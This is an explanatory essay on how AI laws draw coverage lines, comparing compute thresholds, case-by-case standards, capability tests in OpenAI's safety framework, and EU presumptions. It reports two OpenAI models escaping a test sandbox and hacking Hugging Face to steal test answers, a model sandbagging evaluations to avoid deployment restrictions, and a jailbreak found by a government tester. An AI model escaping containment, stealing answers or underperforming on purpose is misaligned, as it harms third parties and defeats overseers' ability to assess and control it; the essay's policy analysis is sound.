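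WorldCom, AT&T and other long-distance companies argued that a competitor can install equipment and still win few customers, and that the FCC had chosen the percentages arbitrarily. The court conceded that installed equipment might well be a poor measure of market share. But equipment stays in place even if the company that installed it fails, so a local monopolist gains less by driving rivals out. The only alternative the companies proposed was a painstaking study of each market, and the court accepted ease of administration as a legitimate reason to avoid one.

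In reviewing the FCC's percentages, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air", but that its number only has to fall within a "zone of reasonableness". The FCC had looked at some actual markets, and one piece of evidence showed that competitors with equipment in about 18 percent of wire centers had more than 2,000 miles of their own fiber.

If Congress let the Commerce Department set a compute threshold, developers could go to court and ask for the reasoning behind it, which they can't usefully do when the figure is in a statute. They might also have a better chance than WorldCom had, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. That leaves an agency less discretion when its number depends on what a statute means.

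### The 45-million-user line in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a bright line at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates platforms that reach it as "very large", which gives them extra duties. For example, they must offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data.

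The German fashion site Zalando was the first platform to challenge its designation, according to Kroet's *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules* (2025). Zalando sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform under the Act. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando estimated around 30 million from the value of the other sellers' sales. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen those sellers' products, so the General Court, the EU's lower court, allowed the Commission to count every visitor. The court also rejected Zalando's arguments that the rules were too uncertain, treated platforms unequally and imposed a disproportionate burden.

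Zalando counted a third fewer users than the Digital Services Act's threshold for very large platforms, while the Commission counted nearly twice the threshold. Even a user count depended on who qualified as a user and what records the company kept. Developers and regulators could have a similar dispute over which fine-tuning runs and synthetic data belong in a compute total.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself but did not dispute that it exceeded it, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2026) notes. Amazon argued that illegal goods were mainly on small marketplaces, social networks and the darknet, so the Act put its extra duties on the safer companies. It also pointed out that a platform could reach a large part of one country's population and still avoid those duties. A site used by half of all Germans, for instance, would have about 42 million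 users, which is below the threshold.

The General Court of the European Union (2025) dismissed the case in November. It held that EU lawmakers have broad discretion in this area, so they violate equal treatment only if a distinction is "arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate" for the law's purpose. A marketplace with 45 million users may expose a significant part of the EU's population to illegal content, and a good record so far does not rule that out. A platform confined to one country is less likely to create an EU-wide risk. Amazon told reporters it intended to appeal, according to SpaceDaily.

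Defenders of compute thresholds can use only part of this reasoning. The number of users is part of the harm that the Digital Services Act addresses, because a dangerous toy on a larger marketplace reaches more people. Performing 10^26 operations doesn't in itself hurt anyone, so defenders of SB 53's threshold have to show that models trained with that much compute tend to have abilities that could hurt people.

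The companies in these cases were also not close to the line, unlike the parties the continuity argument describes. Louisville Gas had borrowed for six times as long as the cutoff, through a large bond issue. Brandeis thought its deed so unlike the exempt mortgages that the company could not rely on the unfairness to borrowers who were close to the line. Zalando was far from the line by either count. Companies that call a line arbitrary often object to being covered at all, and a small change in the number would not satisfy them.

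### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is one of the most detailed defenses of compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They therefore want regulators to use it as an initial filter. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the line would have to notify the government and test the model. The test results, rather than the amount of compute, would generally determine which safety measures the developer has to take.

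Supporters of compute thresholds agree that tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but regulators need a filter they can apply before there is a model to test. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without disclosing how the model works.

Heim and Koessler also consider whether developers will evade the rule by staying just under the line. With a given design and training method, less compute generally produces a weaker model, so a developer who shortens a training run to stay below 10^26 gives up some capability. They see better algorithms as gradual progress across the field, not as circumvention. This answers the worry about deliberate evasion well, but it does not answer Ball's argument about cost.

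Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* appeared in October 2024, a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom had asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. The essay argued that somebody first has to decide which systems to evaluate. Suppose developers release 2,000 models a year, ten of them above the compute threshold, and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $1 billion, compared with $5 million for the ten. The essay accepts that the cheaper approach would miss some dangerous models.

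It also proposed that lawmakers could set the line above the compute used to train GPT-4, then a leading model, and below what they expected for GPT-5. They could raise the line if tests of the models above it found nothing dangerous. This asks more of lawmakers than Holmes did, because each round of testing would give them evidence about where to put the next line. The method is less helpful once a test finds something dangerous. The line then has to stay where it is, and perhaps come down as training becomes more efficient, a question the essay deliberately set aside.

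Neither defense supports a law that keeps a model off the market just because it is large. *Transformer*'s essay calls that use of a threshold foolish. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

### Why small developers may want a high, clear number

A high compute threshold exempts anyone who can't afford that much compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as an advantage, because regulators can focus on potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers.

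A compute threshold's clarity matters as well as its level. A startup that trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens can multiply the two figures together, then by six, to get 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of California's threshold. It can tell within a minute that it is not a frontier developer. Under a capability threshold, it might have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

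Some opponents of broad AI regulation like narrow lines for related reasons. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, considered SB 1047 heavy-handed, but its late-2025 commentary *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 for its "clear and narrow scope" and for leaving room for experiments by requiring disclosure rather than approval. The commentary also expressed concern that other states would adopt different definitions. A Michigan bill, for instance, had no compute threshold and covered anyone who had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

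Sparing small developers is a reason to set the line high, but that reason concerns who can afford to comply, not which models are dangerous. A small team could still build something harmful. A high line also protects small developers less as computing gets cheaper, as Heim and Koessler point out, whereas SB 53's revenue test would still spare small companies most of the duties.

The Reason Foundation also warned that the number would go out of date, citing a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about four and a half years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that puts the doubling time for language models at nine months, which would shorten that time to two and a half years.

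### How much the argument excuses

The continuity argument fully answers the complaint that 10^26 could as well have been 2 × 10^26. It is a much weaker defense of a threshold that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a state let only people taller than 5 feet 9 inches drive at night. Height is continuous, the state has to say yes or no to each driver, and someone a quarter of an inch too short hardly differs from someone who just qualifies. Every step of the argument holds, but the law is absurd because height has almost nothing to do with driving safely. The same argument could also be used to defend a highway speed limit of 8 mph, which measures something relevant but is far too low.

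Two models just above and below a compute threshold may also differ greatly in what they can do, even though they used nearly the same amount of compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually used only about 1 percent as much compute as that run. Two models at 10^26 operations could therefore differ more in ability than the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds would suggest. Speed limits have a similar problem, since a loaded truck at 65 mph is more dangerous than a small car at the same speed, but police can tell the two apart, and some states set a lower limit for trucks.

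The sorites argument also applies to a line only at a single moment. Even if 10^26 was a reasonable threshold in 2025, the argument gives no reason to think it will be reasonable in 2029.

Holmes would still have struck down a line that was very wide of any reasonable mark. To apply his test, a judge needs some idea of where the mark is. For speed limits, a judge could use crash records to reject a highway limit of 8 mph or 200 mph. Without such records for compute, a judge would struggle to say that a threshold of 10^26, or even 10^24, was too far from the mark, so the legislature's number is harder to challenge in court when less is known about the harm.

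This may be the right approach for judges, who know no more about AI models than legislators do. But a court that upholds a threshold decides only that the legislature was entitled to choose it. A legislator deciding how to vote still has to ask whether another test would classify the models better.

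## The case for judging each model or developer by a standard

A legislator who doubts that compute is a good proxy for danger could have someone judge the danger directly. The law might require developers to take reasonable care before releasing a model, or apply its duties to any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a dangerous capability takes less compute each year, a standard can still cover later models, because they could do the same damage.

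### What Kennedy and Sunstein held against rules

In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), the Harvard law professor Duncan Kennedy described a standard as a command that refers directly to one of the law's aims, such as fairness or due care. A judge applying it has to establish the facts and then weigh them against that aim.

Kennedy's example of a rule is an age of majority of 21, meant to protect people who are too immature to make their own decisions. The rule will stop some mature 19-year-olds from making binding contracts and let some immature 30-year-olds make them. A judge who can see that a 19-year-old is mature must still treat him as a child, so in Kennedy's view a rule requires officials to be arbitrary.

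He didn't conclude that rules are a mistake. Officials who apply a standard can also be arbitrary, letting bribes or politics decide a case while they talk about fairness. A lawmaker who adopts a rule is betting that its "mechanical" errors will do less harm than the bias and uncertainty of a standard. Whether that is a good bet depends on who would apply the standard, which for AI has often been the developer.

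Kennedy reports an argument that standards can deter people who look for gaps in rules. A rule tells a dishonest seller exactly how much he may conceal, so he can "walk the line". If he can't predict what a judge will call fraud, he may be more honest than the law requires. A developer walks the line in the same way if it ends a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid California's duties, whereas a duty of reasonable care would give it no number to stop at.

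Kennedy gives three replies. First, uncertainty also deters honest people. Second, a vague threat may deter nobody if the penalty seems unlikely. Third, a clear rule can put potential victims on their guard, as when buyers inspect goods because they know the law will not protect them. The first two replies apply to AI as much as to fraud, but the third has little force here because people whom a biological weapon might kill cannot inspect the model beforehand.

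The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, made two further objections to rules. The first is that rules become outdated as circumstances change. In 1958, for example, Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists later learned to detect carcinogens in tiny amounts, and the ban came to cover additives that posed almost no risk. The second is that officials who have to apply a rule that gives foolish results tend to bend it quietly, so they still use discretion but nobody can inspect how they use it.

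Sunstein also saw dangers in having no rules. He thought officials and citizens should sometimes be free to relax a rule, as a police officer does by ignoring a car going 67 mph on an empty road. Otherwise, he wanted lawmakers to look closely at each setting before choosing between rules and case-by-case judgment.

Standards seem to suit new and fast-changing conduct because lawmakers don't yet know enough to write a good rule. Kennedy points out that reformers who are unsure how far to go can start with a standard, and may learn from experience how to write something more precise. But he distrusts the general claim that change calls for standards. He cites one scholar who argued that shifting moral views about unmarried mothers required individual decisions, and two others who argued that changing morals made rigid rules essential when doctors and parents decide the fate of severely disabled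 newborns. He can think of no principle that reconciles the two arguments.

The uncertainty about AI is mostly about facts rather than morals, which helps the case for standards. Hardly anyone disputes that a model shouldn't help to kill thousands of people, but which models could do so changes from year to year, and a fixed number is poorly suited to changing facts. People have more reason to fear a judge's discretion and want a rule when they disagree about morals.

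### Leaving AI to the general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) proposes leaving AI mostly to existing laws. Whatever the technology, tort law makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause, and consumer protection law forbids deception. He wants courts to apply these general duties to AI one dispute at a time, after harm has occurred and both sides have presented the facts to a judge.

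Dickinson argues that legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop, that the largest companies have the most influence over the rules, and that agencies take so long to write a rule that it may be obsolete when it takes effect. He grants that most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a duty to drive reasonably, which Montana tried in the 1990s. But a judge deciding what is reasonable can take account of a new kind of model without waiting for legislators to amend a statute.

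An incident in July 2026 suggests how a standard could work. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of a locked-down test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Under the general law, Hugging Face could ask a court whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain the models. The judge would not need to know how many operations were used to train them, and a small developer that was equally careless could also owe compensation.

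Dickinson's main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers who broke into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every machine on the internet. The Act also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", so once office computers were common, an employee who checked social media against company policy was arguably committing a crime. The US Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, when it ruled six to three for a police officer who had looked up a license plate for personal reasons.

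Dickinson takes the episode to show what happens when legislators write laws for a particular technology. But it is an odd argument for leaving more to judges, because the phrase that caused the trouble was vague and the federal appeals courts disagreed about it for decades. A developer trying to learn what "reasonable care" requires might have to wait just as long.

A bigger difficulty is timing, because Dickinson wants innovation to go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm. That works for a chatbot that defames somebody, because the victim can sue and other developers can learn from the judgment. But a startup with $100 million in revenue could not pay for the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 targets, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Judges would also have no more past accidents to learn from than lawmakers do, so the standard would stay vague.

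Dickinson's position also reverses a pattern that Kennedy described. Kennedy thought that people who value self-reliance tend to favor strict rules, while people who believe we owe each other more tend to favor standards. Dickinson strongly supports free enterprise, yet he prefers standards. The two views are compatible because courts would apply his standards only after harm, which leaves developers free until then. If officials instead applied an equally open standard before release, licensing only models that seemed safe enough, they would have far more power over developers than a compute threshold gives them.

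### Thresholds for what a model can do

A capability threshold is triggered by what a model can do, as judged from tests, rather than by the resources used to train it. Unlike tort law, it can apply before anyone is hurt. The leading AI companies already use such thresholds in their safety policies, so there is some evidence of how they work.

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs extra safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has pledged to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

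OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a programming model, defines a model as High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI calls this a threshold, but it is a standard, because somebody has to decide which targets are reasonably hardened and which vulnerabilities matter.

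An advantage of the definition over a fixed compute threshold is that a law using it would adjust to better defenses as well as to cheaper training. As defenders improve their systems, a "hardened" target becomes harder to break into, so a model has to be more capable to qualify.

To apply the definition, OpenAI studied past attacks that had done severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched each skill with a test. One uses professional-level hacking puzzles, and another uses attacks on a simulated network. The test for consistency, CVE-Bench, measures how reliably a model can exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI regarded high scores on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, because real networks are messier than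 the tests and have people defending them.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI still wasn't certain that GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition, but treated it as High because the company could no longer rule that out.

The two models scored 90 percent and 87 percent on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. If this is the test the older model failed, those few attempts separated a model that needed the extra safeguards from one that didn't. Holmes's point about lines applies here too, since OpenAI had to give a yes-or-no answer about abilities that differ by degree.

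### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) set out the argument on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. The Midas Project says OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had classed the model as High and had apparently released it without those safeguards.

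OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI had given this reading in a note in the system card, where it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating alone was enough to require the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

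OpenAI's answer also depended on a second standard, long-range autonomy, which it had no good way to apply. In April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing tests. Ten months later, OpenAI still had no robust test or cutoff, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

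OpenAI treated its doubts about cybersecurity and autonomy in opposite ways. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity. It lacked a reliable test of autonomy, but took the absence of evidence as a reason not to apply the further safeguards. Either approach may be reasonable, but the choice between them can matter more than the definition, and OpenAI made that choice itself.

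The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Kennedy warned that in situations like this, a vague command may deter less than a modest but certain penalty.

Kennedy also explained when a standard is most likely to fail. Suppose a court thinks the police give too little weight to suspects' rights. If the court could decide every case itself, a standard of fair treatment might serve it best. But the police will apply the law first, so the court does better with a plain rule, such as a duty to tell suspects their rights before questioning them. OpenAI wrote its framework, applied it to a product it wanted to sell and then interpreted the disputed sentence. A legislature with the same worry about developers has reason to prefer rules or to give the judgment to someone else.

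### Three words in the definition of Critical

In July, the Hugging Face hack prompted a similar argument about the highest level. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

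Calvin thought one of the models in the hack seemed to meet the criteria. The founder of the Midas Project agreed that a plain reading supported this, but he noted that the phrase "all severity levels" gave OpenAI room to argue otherwise. The phrase might require a model to exploit the gravest flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical, the company did not answer directly and referred to a review in progress.

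Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model that was not involved in the hack. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. It called Astra the first model to receive the designation, so OpenAI had evidently not designated either of the July models as Critical.

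The tests of Astra measured its capacity for harm much more directly than a compute total could. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. When experts set the model to work on a hardened browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both, escaped the browser's protections and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

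The standard seems to have affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its monitoring and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the hack. It then decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released the model with the Critical rating, as it announced in its *Safety overview*.

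A licensing authority could have reached the same decision on the same evidence, but OpenAI alone decided what Critical meant, when Astra had reached it and which safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI could also rewrite the policy, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that another version was coming.

### A threshold that depends on a forecast

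A standard can also cover something that has not happened yet. For example, a company's safety policy might require stronger security once AI greatly speeds up the company's own research, or once the company expects it to. The company could then act on a forecast before any particular model had produced the speed-up. A compute threshold applies only to a model that someone has trained or at least planned.

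But outsiders would struggle to tell when the company had crossed such a line. If its current models had already produced enough acceleration, it might have crossed months before it announced anything. If it crossed because of acceleration it expects, the date depends on when it changed its forecast. The evidence that could settle the question concerns the company's research methods, which it has good reason to keep from its rivals.

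### Whether the arbitrary choice has only moved

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that somebody has drawn a line in each of these cases, and that a standard only makes the line harder to see. Horowitz and Sacks could attack the 10^26 and 10^25 thresholds because both numbers were public. OpenAI's reasons for applying one set of safeguards in February rather than another are much harder to examine.

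Publishing the criteria is a partial answer. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because the framework was public, and OpenAI had to defend itself by arguing about what the text meant. Vague words can also become predictable when the people who use them share enough experience. Kennedy notes that the drafters of the American code for commercial contracts chose terms such as "good faith" because they expected merchants to find them more predictable than the intricate rules they replaced. But merchants could draw on long-standing customs, while people who test AI models have had only a few years to develop any.

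More precise criteria would reduce the evaluator's discretion but bring back the complaints about numbers. If California required safeguards for every model that scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench, a developer at 90 could ask why the figure wasn't 91. The test would also go out of date. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI introduced its simulated-network test, added scenarios to it three times, and rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles to remove tasks that had become trivial. By September, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test could not distinguish it from anything stronger.

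A test score is still a better proxy than compute in one important respect, because it measures something the model did. A developer that trains a model to the same abilities with less compute will get about the same score, though a cutoff of 90 percent may be as arbitrary as one of 10^26 operations. OpenAI could also replace an outdated test within months, without new legislation.

Outside evaluators can reduce bias. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex and in about 10 hours found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI also gave early access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran its own tests of the model's hacking ability and used the model to find new software bugs. But both needed OpenAI's permission to test the model, and neither could make the final decision.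 To answer the objection fully, outside evaluators would need a right to see the evidence, freedom to publish their reasons and some assurance that their findings would have consequences.

Even an honest evaluator may get a misleading result if a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately scores below its real ability. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that the model sometimes did this. According to OpenAI, it happened on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A threshold based on training compute avoids this problem, because a model can't change the number of operations a developer used to train it.

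### What sets off the duty to test

A capability threshold cannot determine whether a developer has to run the tests, because nobody knows the result beforehand. OpenAI tested its models because its own policy called for it. A developer without such a policy might never run the tests, and would then have no score to report.

Legislators could require every developer to test every model, but this would be enormously expensive and most of the tests would be unnecessary. They could limit the duty to developers with reason to believe that their model is dangerous, but this would reward companies for not finding out. Otherwise they must base the duty on something a developer knows before testing, such as its revenue, its research spending or the compute it plans to use. Any of these would be a proxy, and people could call its cutoff arbitrary even if, as Heim and Koessler propose, it only decided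 who had to run the tests.

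## The case for combining a number with judgment

With a numerical threshold, developers can tell in advance whether a rule applies to them, and an official using judgment can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. Several laws try to get both advantages by using the number to decide most cases and leaving the unusual ones to an official. The EU AI Act does this with a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that follows from a number unless the affected party proves otherwise.

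### How the European presumption works

The Act defines its top tier with a flexible standard. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page puts a general-purpose model in that tier if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tests and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, so the number only determines who bears the burden of proof.

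Suppose a developer decides in January to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and expects to finish in April. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will cross it.
2. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, because of the model's specific characteristics. (Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models that can significantly affect the EU market.)
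3. If the developer does not prove this, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the top tier.

This developer therefore has to give notice in the winter, months before its model is finished. *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes a lot of planning and that developers set aside the compute at the start.

Early notice is convenient for the regulator but makes it harder for a developer to contest the classification, because the model can't be tested before it exists. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the line, along with anything else that influences "achieved or expected capabilities". The developer could forecast the large model's capabilities from the results of smaller models of the same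 design. Its challenge should also be more likely to succeed at 1.1 × 10^25 operations than at 10^26, so the amount of compute still matters above the line.

According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the argument has to be about what the model can do. Usefulness alone would not remove Horowitz's cancer-curing model from the top tier.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the seven things the Commission must take into account:

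- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute, or a substitute such as training cost or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the results of tests, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

The list gives no weights, but the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission may also refine the criteria, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which the Commission lowered the priority of that work for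 2026.

Rebuttal is meant to correct over-inclusion and designation to correct under-inclusion, but the two are unlikely to work equally well. Developers have more reason to show that a model above the line is harmless than to tell the Commission that a model below it is dangerous. The Act requires notice from any developer whose model has high-impact capabilities, whatever the compute, but no one knows whether a model has those capabilities until someone tests it.

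Mistakes have become more expensive since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission uses a looser version of the same technique at 10^23 operations, where the lighter duties begin. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which is hard for a small developer to assess. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore added an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, or about 17 trillion tokens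 by the usual formula.

The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" and allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it meets the test. Exceptions like this are easy to justify because a transcription model clearly does only one thing. It is much harder to show that a model able to write software can't help with a serious cyberattack.

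### What happened when ByteDance tried to rebut a number

The EU has more experience with presumptions under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and consumers, and holds an entrenched position. The law presumes that a company meets these three criteria if it passes certain numerical thresholds. The company must have had at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

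In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance met the test for market value but not the one for EU turnover. It argued that its value came mostly from its business in China, and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google rather than an entrenched power.

The General Court dismissed the case in *ByteDance v Commission* (2024). It held that the company's high worldwide value and large number of European users showed that it had the money and the potential to profit from those users. TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018, but within a few years it had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, even though its rivals had launched competing services such as Reels and Shorts.

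In the same month that it designated ByteDance, the Commission accepted other companies' arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three met the numerical thresholds. It also made an exception in the other direction in 2024, when it designated Apple's iPadOS although the system had fewer than 45 million users, partly because it had eleven times the required number of business users.

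The AI Act borrows language from the Digital Markets Act, including "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally", so a developer can expect similar skepticism from the Commission and the courts. A developer that contests its classification during training would also have only a forecast to support its case, without the years of figures about users and competitors that were central to ByteDance's dispute over TikTok.

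### Adding a condition, or regulating the company

A legislature can also correct a numerical threshold by adding a second one. California legislators did this in 2024 when they amended SB 1047 to include a minimum training cost of $100 million, because critics had pointed out that cheaper computing would bring ordinary models above 10^26 operations. SB 53's revenue test is another example.

The effect depends on whether a developer has to meet both conditions or only one of them. Take three imaginary developers, a compute line of 10^26 operations and a spending line of $1 billion a year on AI research:

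| Developer | Compute line only | Spending line only | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: 5 × 10^26 operations, $8 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup: 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $300 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Rich company with efficient models: 6 × 10^25 operations, $3 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

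A law that requires both conditions exempts the startup and the efficient company even if their models are dangerous, while a law that requires only one covers both companies even if their models are harmless. Lawmakers who combine two numbers still have to choose which error they prefer, but they keep the main advantage of a rule, which is that each developer can work out whether the law covers it.

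Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would generally drop the compute condition. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They accept proxies, which they say the law uses "all the time", but object to compute as one. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI whichever model it released.

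They also point to dangers that do not come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. Banking law deals with similar problems by regulating the bank itself, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory.

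A company-based law also avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on whatever models it was training or using.

However, some of the difficulty shifts to accounting for a company's spending. The sample statute counts spending on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so its numerical rule depends on a flexible standard. A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that a company at the frontier could hardly hide.

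The more serious problem, which they admit, is under-inclusion. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a law covering only five or ten rich companies would miss most of the developers that mattered. They have no "very good answer" to this beyond investing heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure, and they still think the largest companies would need their own rules. They consider a mixed test of compute and spending a sensible intermediate step.

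### The five fastest laboratories

All these numbers can go out of date. A *relative line* moves automatically because it depends on how a company or model compares with others. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill with a relative line that Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest", without naming them.

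The bill is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would cap the share of computing power that a company could devote to this work and make it wait before using a new model to train others. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described these as "speed limits". The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on their use of computing power, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

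A second report, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the limits as more conditional. According to the report, the office could intervene after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. If the report is right, the bill combines a ranking that determines who is covered with a standard for when the state may act.

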